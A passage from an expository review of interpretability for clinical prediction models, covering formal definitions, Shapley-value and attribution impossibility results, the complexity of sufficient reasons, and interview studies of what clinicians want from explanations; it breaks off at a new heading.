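Suppose a risk score adds 10 points for each unit of some blood test. The scores at 1 and 3 units are 10 and 30, which average 20, the score at 2 units. If the score were instead the square of the test result, the scores at 1 and 3 units would average 5, but the score at 2 units would be 4, so the formula would not hold. For a user who thinks in ranges, the theory provides a different test, which applies to scores that stay constant between boundaries the user has set. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) assigns points to each measurement in this way.

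*Actionable Interpretability* gives an example of a model that one person can follow and another cannot. A medical version could be a laboratory rule to repeat a sample when exactly one of two tests is positive. A student who can only add up points cannot represent this rule, because if each positive test alone brings the total over the threshold, two positive tests will too. A researcher who can add a correction for the case where both are positive can represent it easily.

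The premises help locate the problem with a particular model. A nurse already understands every input to DeepCARS, so the main obstacle is how the network combines the inputs, rather than shared concepts or dependence on them. With an X-ray model, the inputs themselves are a problem, because individual pixels mean nothing to a radiologist. Very large models can have both problems. In Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 concepts labelled by people or software, the group found that predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which is still far too many for a person to follow.

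The group then converts the symmetries into training penalties and model structures. It also argues that once someone has chosen the premises, interpretability is a formal property of a model that researchers can measure without a user study. This goes too far, because the formulas contain the user's own concept scores and the kinds of combination the user can manage, which only people can supply. The eight-feature model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used for apartment prices passes the straight-line test, yet people who saw its weights were worse at predicting its output. A developer who assumed that users can reason about any weighted sum would have certified that model as interpretable.

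The list of premises is not settled either. *Actionable Interpretability* had four symmetries, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the new list of three is complete.

### Causal accounts of shared concepts

Researchers who study causation had already asked what it takes for a model's concept to match a person's. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat the person as a second observer who looks at the same case as the model and describes it in their own vocabulary. A pathologist may need the word "intraepithelial", which most patients don't understand, so an explanation that uses it is interpretable to the pathologist but not to those patients.

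They imagine, as a test, that the person has a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the model's internal scores. If only the "size" knob moves a score, the person can safely name that score "size". Formally, each score must match one human concept. It must stay the same as long as that concept does, whatever else changes, and on average it must move in only one direction as the concept increases.

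The Standard Interpretable Model also requires scores to move in the right direction, but its symmetries can miss a fault that can be caught by requiring that nothing else move a score. Suppose a radiologist records bone spurs only as present or absent. In practice the Standard Interpretable Model compares pairs of cases that the user scores differently, so it does not limit how a diagnostic model scores two patients who both have spurs. The diagnostic model might give 0.9 to scans from a specialist clinic and 0.7 to equally clear scans from a general one. Its diagnosis could then depend on the clinic even though the only concept it officially uses is "bone spur".

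This is called concept leakage, and it happens in practice. Marconato and colleagues describe models trained to score only the shape and size of an object in an image. A second model could use those scores to predict the object's position better than chance.

A hospital cannot change one sign in a patient while holding the others fixed, so it has to rely on records, in which signs tend to occur together. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that if two properties always change together in the data, a method cannot identify which of them a score represents. If nearly every patient with a fever also has a fast pulse, a score labelled "fever" could equally be measuring pulse. To distinguish them, the developer would need to find enough patients who have only one of the two.

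*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) looks inside the model instead of comparing it with a person. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be following, then checks whether the network's internal causes and effects match it. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, identifies the interchange intervention as the main technique.

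A researcher might propose that a network raises a sepsis alert when it detects both infection and organ failure. To test this, the researcher could run the network on Ann, who has an infection but no organ failure, and on Bob, who has organ failure. The researcher would then run it on Ann again, replacing the internal numbers thought to represent organ failure with those from Bob's run. If the proposal is right, the network should now raise an alert for Ann. If it doesn't, either those numbers don't represent organ failure or the network isn't following the proposed algorithm.

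Inference equivariance cannot make this distinction, because it compares only final answers, and two systems can give identical answers for different reasons. Causal abstraction, however, does not include a user. The researcher decides whether the proposed algorithm is simple enough, and a nurse might disagree. For large networks, researchers usually aim for an approximate match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, so they also have to decide how close the match must be.

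### When the clinician is wrong

These definitions compare a model with a person, who may be mistaken. The effect of a mistake depends on what *h* stands for, which differs between the group's papers. In the main example in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, the user works out whether a number is even from their own knowledge of arithmetic, so *h* is what the user believes about the world. In *Actionable Interpretability*, *h* is the user's mental model of the system.

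Across the eight kinds of patient, the clinician's own judgment matches the model for 96% of patients. But a clinician who has learned that the model also raises an alert for low blood pressure alone can predict its output for every patient and still think those alerts are unnecessary.

If *h* is the clinician's own judgment, a model that corrects a common medical error counts as less interpretable than one that repeats it. That would be a bad goal, so it is better to define *h* as the clinician's prediction of the model's output.

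Comparing the model with the clinician's own judgment is still a good way to find mistakes. Any doctor reading the predictions in Lipton's pneumonia example would have objected to the low risks for patients with asthma. But the comparison does not show who is right. Low blood pressure alone might be an early sign of sepsis that the clinician has overlooked, and only what later happened to those patients could show whether it is.

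### When clinicians disagree

Each clinician has a different *h*, so a model can be interpretable to one doctor on a ward and not to another. An obvious remedy is to let a panel vote, as researchers often do to settle labels. But a panel can be inconsistent even when its members all reason in the same way. Suppose three doctors agree that sepsis means infection together with organ failure, and they examine the same patient:

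| | Infection? | Organ failure? | Sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor B | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that learned both concepts from the majority labels and then applied the rule that all three doctors accept would diagnose sepsis, but the majority would say that the patient does not have it. The model's diagnosis differs from the panel's even though the model uses the panel's concepts and rule.

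A developer can avoid this by measuring agreement with each doctor separately and reporting the spread. This also shows where the doctors disagree. If they differ over whether a patient has organ failure, a clearer explanation of the model will not help, and the hospital may need to agree on a threshold first. Marconato and colleagues raise a related worry that concept labels from existing datasets may use a familiar name in a sense that a particular expert would not accept.

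### Knowledge that clinicians cannot put into words

Experienced nurses sometimes say a patient looks unwell before any measurement has changed, but cannot name what they noticed. This seems to be a serious problem for a theory in which the user has a fixed vocabulary.

Inference equivariance can be tested even when nurses cannot give reasons for their answers, because it compares only the answers. The symmetry for shared concepts can also be tested without a definition of "looks unwell". A nurse says which of two patients looks worse, for enough pairs, and the developer checks whether the model's score puts them in the same order.

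The nurse must still be fairly consistent, and the model must receive the relevant information. If the nurse is reacting to grey skin or a change in how the patient talks, and the model has only vital signs, rankings cannot align the model with the nurse. Rankings also do not help with the third premise, because a nurse who cannot say how "looks unwell" combines with a fast pulse has not given the developer a set of formulas to stay within.

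### When the model has found something new

A model may respond to a pattern that medicine has no name for. That part of the model is uninterpretable under the premise of shared concepts, and a developer who restricts the model to existing concepts will remove it. This makes the model less accurate when the pattern helps predict the outcome. It also defeats the purpose of a model built to make discoveries.

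Joshi and colleagues warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto a model's unfamiliar structure and suggest that researchers may have to invent new words for some of what they find. Joshi and colleagues also cite some evidence that people can learn such concepts. In work by Schut and colleagues, chess grandmasters improved with the help of concepts extracted from a chess-playing program.

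*Foundations of Interpretable Models* allows that any function is interpretable in principle, because a person can study it as scientists study nature, forming hypotheses about what its terms mean and revising those hypotheses until they can predict the function's output. A fixed vocabulary is therefore a reasonable assumption for a night nurse with one minute to act on an alert, but not for a research team with a year to study the model.

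### Whether a universal definition can exist

Kevin Murphy wrote in a 2023 machine learning textbook, quoted by Barbiero and colleagues, that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". The usual reason is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. Kim, who co-wrote the definition based on predicting a method's results, made a similar point about explanation in a 2021 talk, *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*. From the 1940s onwards, philosophers proposed one general model of explanation after another, and later turned to theories that take account of context. Kim doubted that anyone would find a single best model without considering context.

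Barbiero and colleagues answer, correctly, that a definition can include the user and still be exact. A dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram is exact, although the amount differs from patient to patient. Similarly, whether a given nurse can predict a given model's output on a given set of patients is a definite fact.

But the reply is consistent with much of what Murphy said. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* itself describes its definition as "not universal". The later papers offer a formula that has to be filled in with the user's concepts and the combinations the user can manage, so two hospitals could accept the same formula and still disagree about whether the same model is interpretable.

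*Information Science Principles of Machine Learning* (Xu, 2025) proposes a universal definition of interpretability and proves that a model is interpretable exactly when certain information can be recovered from it. The proof assumes ideal conditions without noise. Even under those conditions, recovering information is different from understanding it, because anyone with access to a neural network can copy its stored numbers without learning why it gave a patient a score of 96.

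Filling in the formula is the harder job for a hospital. The hospital has to ask clinicians to rank pairs of patients on each concept, then find out how many concepts they can combine correctly in the time they have. Like the requirements templates, the formula doesn't specify a purpose, so the hospital must also decide whether clinicians are supposed to predict the model's output, catch its mistakes or choose a treatment, and then test them on that task.

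## Formal tests of whether an explanation is true to the model

A hospital that already runs DeepCARS, the cardiac arrest network, has to rely on post hoc explanations and needs to know whether they are correct. A definition of an interpretable model is of little use to it.

### Evidence and its interpretation

An explanation is faithful if it is true to the model, and plausible if it is convincing, whether or not it is true. *Machine Learning Models Explanations as Interpretations of Evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2025) clarifies the difference by splitting every explanation into evidence and interpretation. The evidence is information from the model, such as its stored numbers or its outputs on altered cases, and the interpretation is the meaning a person gives it. Explanations usually go wrong in the interpretation, because the numbers have no meaning by themselves.

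Their clearest example is attention. Many networks that process text calculate attention weights, which set how much each word counts when the network combines the words. Later experiments disproved the common and plausible interpretation that a large weight means the word mattered a lot to the output. Linear regression has the opposite problem, because its weights describe the model completely but someone without statistical training may not understand them.

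Rizzo and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation's faithfulness as Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ. For each step *i* of the model's calculation, φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step, and εᵢ is how much the evidence bears on it. They give no general way to measure φᵢ, so the formula is more a way to organize the question than a test. In practice, researchers test a consequence of the interpretation. For example, the Grad-CAM paper tests its method, which draws heat maps on images, by covering parts of an image and checking whether the output changes most when the covered parts are those the map marked as important.

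User studies can measure plausibility but not faithfulness, and the two can conflict. A faithful explanation of a genomic model may have to list many genetic markers and pathways, and a version short enough for a clinic visit would leave most of them out. A doctor treating sepsis has little time to read any explanation. Rizzo and colleagues discuss these cases without testing them, and conclude that faithfulness is essential and plausibility merely desirable. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous, such as one that cites fever as the reason for a sepsis alert when a blood culture order had set it off.

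### The Shapley value

The game-theory formula behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output to expect when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, give the contribution of input *i* out of *n* inputs as

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

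The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is how much *i* adds once the inputs in *S* are known, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula has four properties:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output, *v* of the empty set.
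- Two inputs that always add the same amount get equal contributions.
- An input that never adds anything gets zero.
- If one model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

These are reasonable rules for dividing a total, but none of them concerns what would happen if an input changed, which is what a clinician is likely to think the result shows. The table illustrates the difference with three invented models that score a patient on just two inputs, fast breathing and a fast pulse. The baseline is a patient with neither sign.

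| | Model A: needs both signs | Model B: adds them up | Model C: needs either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast breathing only | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Fast pulse only | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Both signs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of each sign, for a patient with both | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| That patient's score if the pulse returned to normal | 10 | 30 | 50 |

In model A, if breathing is counted first, it adds nothing and the pulse then adds 40. If the pulse is counted first, it adds nothing and breathing then adds 40, so each averages 20. Models B and C also give each a value of 20, although they combine pulse and breathing differently. A nurse who reads "pulse: +20" and expects a normal pulse to lower the score by 20 would be right only about model B. The score would fall by 40 in model A and would not change in model C.

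### Proof that attributions can be uninformative

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up as in the first Shapley property. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would have had alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline case to the patient.

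A model whose only input is the pulse illustrates the idea behind the proof. The SHAP value is then the patient's score minus the average score. Suppose two such models both give 60 at a pulse of 115 and both average 36 across all patients, so the pulse gets +24 in each. Near 115, the first model's score rises with the pulse and the second's falls, so at 105 they might give 55 and 65. The attribution depends on how each model scores patients far from this one, so it does not show which way the score moves nearby.

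The theorem says that for any two ways a model might behave near a patient, no rule that looks only at the attribution can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing. Formally, the rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. It makes these assumptions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for inputs with many separate values.
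- Some of the baseline cases lie outside the range in question.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which must include functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

The last assumption matters most. The guarantee fails because the rule would be wrong about some network in the class, but it might be right about the network a hospital bought. To test the rule on real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight public datasets, none of them clinical. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at the case's own values, sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but every method was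 close to chance on images.

The theorem implies that a Shapley value near zero does not, in general, mean that a feature has no effect, though this inference is common in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

Attributions describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input. A user can also query the model directly. If a nurse wants to know how the score depends on the pulse, software can rerun the network at every pulse from 60 to 140 with every other input fixed, which takes 81 runs. Checking many inputs together requires far more. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take about 20,000 runs to detect a model's dependence on ten pixels of an X-ray watermark more than 90% of the time, assuming a limit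 on how steeply the output can change.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit, which applies to ranking inputs by their importance across a whole model when those inputs tend to rise and fall together. They require the ranking to match the model's attributions, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and put every pair of inputs in order.

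The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. Suppose pulse and breathing rate carry nearly the same information, and two training runs produce equally good models, one relying more on pulse and the other more on breathing rate. A ranking that matches each model must put pulse first for one and breathing rate first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same between training runs cannot match both.

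The result assumes that training can produce both models. If breathing predicts cardiac arrest much better than the pulse does, every training run may rank breathing higher, and then there is no conflict. But the conflict seems to be common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and on breast cancer data the order flipped in 48% of comparisons. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable. A hospital that uses one fixed version of a network can ignore the problem until the company updates it. Staff may then see a new "most important" measurement even though nothing about their patients has changed.

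### Why two methods disagree about one patient

Attributions for the same model can also conflict. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats this as separate from disagreement between equally accurate models because it has a different cause. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). It argues that most such conflicts arise because the methods calculate different quantities, rather than from errors.

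Even a linear model can produce one. Suppose a score rises by 1 point for each extra heartbeat a minute and by 3 points for each extra breath a minute. A patient has a pulse of 115 and takes 22 breaths a minute, while the average patient has a pulse of 85 and takes 18.

| Method | Pulse | Breathing | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | Breathing |
| SHAP, compared with the average patient | 30 | 12 | Pulse |
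| SHAP, compared with a cardiac ward (average pulse 110, breathing 18) | 5 | 12 | Breathing |

All three rows are correct. The gradient shows which measurement changes the score more per unit, and SHAP shows which accounts for more of the difference from a chosen group.

Calculating *v*(*S*) also involves choosing how the software fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. For example, a model might use only breathing, giving 50 points if it is fast and 10 if not. Suppose half of all patients have fast breathing, and exactly those patients have a fast pulse. The average score is 30, which leaves 20 points to divide between the two signs for a patient who has both. If the software fills in breathing at random, the pulse gets 0 and breathing gets 20. If it uses the fact that a fast pulse implies fast breathing, each gets 10, although the model doesn't use the pulse. The first method describes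 the model better, but it tests the model on patients who don't exist, with a fast pulse and slow breathing, and the network may behave oddly on those.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to the same two sources, interactions between inputs and correlations among them. It proposes dividing patients into groups in which these matter less. In model A, the pulse adds 40 points for patients with fast breathing and nothing for the rest, so a separate explanation for each group would be clearer than a single value of 20.

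A developer who finds that two explanation methods rank the inputs differently should first check that both explain the same output with the same inputs, then compare their baselines and how they fill in unknown values. If one method gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, that method is unstable. A doctor who sees only the two conflicting lists can't run these checks.

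### Sufficient reasons

Some researchers avoid dividing up credit and look for a set of inputs that settles the prediction. A sufficient reason is a set *S* such that, if the inputs in *S* keep the patient's values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take:

*f*(*x*_S; *z*_rest) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*

Take the earlier sepsis model with three signs, which raises an alert if blood pressure is low or if the patient has both fever and fast breathing. For a patient with all three signs, the search goes like this:

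1. Fever alone is not sufficient, because without the other two signs the model would wait. Fast breathing alone fails for the same reason.
2. Low blood pressure alone is sufficient, because the model raises an alert whatever the other signs are. This is the smallest sufficient reason.
3. Fever and fast breathing together are also sufficient, and neither can be dropped. This reason is minimal in a weaker sense: no part of it is enough, but a smaller reason exists elsewhere.

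If the baseline were a patient with no signs, the Shapley values would be 2/3 for low blood pressure and 1/6 for each of the other signs. Low blood pressure would correctly rank first, but the values would not show that it was enough by itself.

Because *every* combination must give the same prediction, the smallest sufficient reason for a real network may include nearly all the inputs. A looser version requires only that the prediction hold for, say, 90% of patients who share the chosen values. For a patient whose only sign is fever, the model waits, and the exact reason is normal blood pressure and normal breathing. In the invented population of 1,000 patients from the earlier example, 910 had normal blood pressure, and the model would wait for 850 of them, or 93%. Normal blood pressure alone is therefore a 90% reason. It is shorter, but it is wrong about the other 60, who have both fever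 and fast breathing.

### The cost of finding the shortest reason

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how much computation it takes to answer such questions about different kinds of model. They proposed calling one kind of model more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is fundamentally easier to answer for that kind. A decision tree here is a chart of yes/no questions that ends in a prediction.

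| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| What is the smallest change that flips the prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many of the possible cases that share these values get an alert? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

"Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method can guarantee this unless P = NP or a similar result that few researchers expect turns out to be true. For a linear model, software can sort the inputs by how strongly each supports the prediction, then add them to a set, strongest first, until the remaining inputs can't change the prediction. This method doesn't work for a tree, and for a network even checking one candidate set is hard.

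These results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than linear models or trees, but which of the other two is easier depends on the question. The results also assume yes/no inputs and describe the worst case. A tree with seven inputs poses no difficulty, because there are only 128 sets of inputs to try. A small network can still be a problem, because for each set the software must rule out every combination of values that the remaining inputs could take.

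Later work ruled out some ways around this difficulty. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended the results to networks with continuous inputs, such as blood pressure, and showed that even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is hard. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves a similar result for trees. The weaker kind of minimal reason is easier to find for a tree, because software can start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time. But *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that finding even this kind is hard when the reason needs to hold only 90% of the time, except in special kinds of tree.

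When a patient is known only to have normal blood pressure, the probability that the model's output is "wait" is 93%. Adding that the patient has a fever lowers this to 71%, because the output is "wait" for only 150 of the 210 patients with normal blood pressure and a fever. A set of inputs can therefore fail the test even when a smaller set inside it passes, so software that drops inputs one at a time may stop too early.

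Shapley values can be hard to compute even for readable models. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz studied additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Shapley values for the total score are easy to compute if the curves are simple. They are hard to compute for the yes/no alert, because the software has to count how many combinations of inputs cross the threshold. The counting becomes easy again if the points are small whole numbers and each input has only a few possible values, which helps with scores that nurses add up by hand.

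The newest result, in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), concerns reasons that hold on average over a stored set of patients. Software can efficiently find a minimal reason of this kind for any model, including a neural network, but finding one for a single patient remains hard. A purchasing committee could therefore learn which measurements usually determine DeepCARS's alerts more easily than a nurse could learn which ones determined a particular alert, although the guarantee covers only the stored patients.

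These theorems rule out a method that is always fast and always right, but they don't rule out software that finds a good reason quickly in most cases. Developers can train a network to output a short reason with each prediction, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur did. During training, their method keeps the inputs the network chose as its reason, changes the others, and penalizes the network if its prediction changes or if it chose too many inputs. This makes the reasons shorter and quicker to produce, but someone still has to test whether each one is sufficient.

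### Faithful explanations that answer no question

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful yet add nothing to the prediction. A medical example would be "the score is 96 because the network's calculation came to 96". The paper proposes a stricter condition, that the explanation must narrow down how the model could behave. But any narrowing counts, even if it doesn't help the reader.

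Suppose the software correctly reports that the patient's age and breathing rate are sufficient for the alert. The night nurse already knew the patient's age and wants to know why the alert came now and not at the previous set of observations. Shapley values could help explain this if the software used the previous observations as the baseline instead of the average patient. Shapley values satisfy the same four properties with either baseline, so those properties are no reason to prefer one, and a developer who hasn't asked any nurses will probably keep the average patient.

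## Asking clinicians: interviews, surveys and roundtables

The simplest way to learn which explanations clinicians need is to ask them. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They held the interviews before introducing any model, so that the answers could still influence what the hospital built. They called the work an exploratory pilot and believed it was the first attempt to find out what these two groups needed from explanations.

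### Choosing participants

The Toronto researchers used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. All ten clinicians already knew about machine learning tools in medicine, and some took part in research on them. Five had finished their specialist training and five were still training.

Participants like these can discuss a prediction model without a long introduction, but they may not want the same things as colleagues who have never used one. They were also all doctors, so the study is weak evidence about what nurses need. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The researchers started with clinicians they had worked with and asked them for further names, a method called snowball sampling.

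Busy clinicians often refuse to be interviewed. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) invited 26 clinicians in the Netherlands, and eight took part. Eight of the others said they had no time and ten gave no reason. These refusals probably bias the results, because a doctor who cannot spare half an hour for an interview may also have less patience for a long explanation on a screen.

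Mingels and colleagues also interviewed eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. They reasoned that clinicians might not think to ask for everything they need to use a model safely. The two groups disagreed on some points. Several AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended population, while some clinicians thought doctors should decide this themselves.

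### Writing the scenario and the questions

Interviewers usually describe a scenario, because few clinicians can specify an algorithm but they can say what they would want to do in a familiar situation. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), which reports interviews with doctors and teachers, gives the example of a doctor who wants to check whether a recommendation took drug contraindications into account. The doctor can ask for that without knowing what a "variable" or "parameter" is.

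In the Toronto scenario for intensive care, a model updates each patient's risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes and raises an alarm for a patient whose doctor had not suspected an arrest. In the emergency scenario, a model ranks arriving patients by urgency and puts someone who looks well in the high-risk group. In both cases the model and the doctor disagree, which is when an explanation is most likely to matter. The clinicians' answers may not apply to the many alerts that a doctor already expected.

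An interview guide lists the topics to cover and leaves the interviewer free to follow up. The Toronto guide went roughly like this:

1. Ask what the clinician understands by "explainability".
2. Present the scenario.
3. Ask how the clinician would check the alert, what they do now when an existing alarm surprises them, and what they would want to know about the system.
4. Ask about particular kinds of explanation that the researchers had taken from the machine learning literature.
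5. List everything that has come up and ask which would be most useful in the scenario.

The question about existing alarms is probably the most reliable, because clinicians can answer it from experience. The fourth step is riskier, because one of its questions was whether it would be useful to see the top measurements driving a prediction, and few doctors would probably say no. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, calls this a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes to any explanation on offer because they see no downside to having it. On a ward, the downside is the time it takes to read. An interviewer could draw attention to this by asking which item the clinician would remove from the screen to make room for the explanation.

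Rahman and colleagues made their scenarios more realistic by showing a working model's predictions for real patients. The model predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger an early warning score. Each screen showed the three main factors behind a prediction according to two explanation methods, which sometimes disagreed. The researchers tested the interview on one participant and then revised the questions.

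The disagreement didn't worry the participants much as long as the alert was accurate. But the researchers had chosen only cases in which the model was right. A nurse who receives an alert doesn't yet know whether it is right, so conflicting explanations might matter much more in practice.

### Turning transcripts into findings

Researchers condense long transcripts by coding them, which means labelling each relevant passage with a short description and then grouping the labels. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, a children's nurse said that moving a patient to another bed needs less explanation than diagnosing pneumonia. The researchers labelled this "complexity of both the patient condition and decisions to be made", along with remarks from five other participants. They placed that label under a broader one about when explanations are useful, within a domain called "explainability and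 actionability".

Another researcher might have labelled the nurse's remark differently, for example as a comment on the harm a mistake could do. To limit this problem, Rahman and colleagues had a second researcher check the coding of every transcript. They then emailed their preliminary findings to all 14 participants, a step known as member checking, and eight replied. Member checking can catch a remark that both researchers misunderstood in the same way. Mingels and colleagues had two more researchers code four interviews, but skipped member checking because they did not want to influence people they might interview again. Tonekaboni and colleagues do not describe their coding, though they print many of the remarks and state how many clinicians from each department made them.

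Those counts are easy to over-interpret. If three of ten clinicians mention something in an open conversation, the other seven may agree with it but not have thought of it.

### Deciding when to stop

Researchers often stop interviewing when new interviews add nothing new on the main topic, a point called saturation. Tonekaboni and colleagues reported reaching it with their ten clinicians and cited earlier work suggesting that about ten interviews are usually enough.

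Ten interviews can miss a common view. If one in five doctors holds a view, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a sample of four, the size of the Toronto emergency group, will include none about 41% of the time. A convenience sample can be more likely to miss the view if the doctors who hold it are less likely to agree to an interview. Saturation also depends on the questions, since similar people answering the same list will soon start to repeat each other.

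Rahman and colleagues analysed their interviews while still recruiting, which at least lets researchers see whether interviews are still producing new material. Mingels and colleagues did not claim to have reached saturation. They decided in advance to recruit eight participants per group because clinicians had little time.

### What the Toronto clinicians asked for

The clinicians mainly thought of explainability as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. This is closer to what Miller calls justification than to an account of what caused the model's output. Tonekaboni and colleagues sorted the answers into five kinds of explanation:

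- **Feature importance:** which measurements drove the prediction, both for this patient and across all patients. Clinicians wanted to compare these with their own judgment, especially when they disagreed with the model.
- **Similar patients:** earlier cases like this one. Clinicians thought these could help with a difficult diagnosis, but did not want them under time pressure in intensive care or the emergency department.
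- **Uncertainty:** how sure the model is about this prediction. Some suggested showing only the predictions the model was very sure of, because staff already receive too many alarms.
- **Changes over time:** which part of the patient's recent course led to the alert.
- **Transparent design:** a model that weighs evidence much as doctors do, such as a decision tree. One senior intensive care doctor wanted to see the equation and its weights, but not if that meant too much detail.

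The researchers also proposed three metrics for judging an explanation. One is whether it suits the task. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, doesn't help if doctors would do the same for a patient of any age. Another is whether it can affect what the clinician does next, such as returning to the bedside or ordering a test. The researchers set no scale or pass mark for either, so a developer would still have to design the measurement.

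The third metric, consistency, is closer to a formal test. The explanation should change noticeably when the prediction changes, but not merely because the developer altered the model's design. SHAP largely meets the first condition because its contributions add up to the output, but Caraker and colleagues showed with retrained models that it can fail the second. The paper supports this metric with technical studies rather than clinicians' statements, so consistency may be more of a researcher's requirement than a clinical one.

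### Developers who set the menu

Four of the five kinds of explanation closely match questions that the Toronto researchers had prepared, and the fifth, transparent design, has no counterpart in their published list. The clinicians did not agree to everything, since they rejected explanations based on similar patients for urgent work. But an explanation that the researchers had not thought of was less likely to come up.

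Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians' Voice*, tried to reduce this problem by not starting from a particular tool. In 11 half-hour interviews, they asked Dutch clinicians from several specialties what they would use AI for, what they hoped for and what worried them. In about half the interviews, clinicians said they wanted to know about the model's background, such as which patients it had learned from and how researchers had validated it. They raised this without being asked, which is better evidence of a need than a yes to a prepared question.

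Even these interviews ended with Röber and colleagues showing clinicians preset options: SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a model made of short rules, all applied to a toy example. The clinicians tended to prefer the SHAP scores, which they found quick to read. However, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of many studies, reports that clinicians often find SHAP hard to interpret. Two of the ten who discussed the methods said they might prefer SHAP only because they already knew it. Others wondered whether a complex decision could really be so simple, which a toy example cannot settle because nobody has to act on it.

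Mingels and colleagues used a menu deliberately. They filled in three reporting formats for the same model and asked participants to comment on each:

| Format | Original purpose | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Model Card | A short technical record for developers | Least popular |
| Model Facts | A compact overview for clinicians, inspired by the fact boxes that describe drugs | Its first page was the most popular, but participants missed details of the training data |
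| TRIPOD-AI | A checklist for research papers | Familiar and more complete, but too technical in places |

None of the three was enough alone. Participants wanted to compare their own patient with the model's training population, see performance in clinically useful terms, and get specific warnings about misuse. They also wanted a short summary inside the software they already used, with more detail on request.

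The examples also helped people express needs that had been vague. Clinicians had said that the training data should resemble their own patients. When they saw the TRIPOD-AI example, they picked out class imbalance, which here meant how unevenly the data covered different groups of patients. The AI experts had raised this imbalance before seeing any example.

The ranking of the formats is less informative, because everyone saw them in the same order and each had a different layout. One used bullet points, another a table and the third continuous prose. A preference for Model Facts could therefore partly be a preference for its layout.

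Another worry is that an introductory talk by researchers could change what clinicians ask for. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a small test of this at Geneva University Hospitals. Participants rated several scenarios on a ten-point scale, heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do, and rated the scenarios again. The average ratings rose by at most 0.25 points, while individual ratings typically varied by two to four points. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one group of volunteers, and the briefing covered the methods' limits, so a sales presentation might have more effect.

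### Question banks
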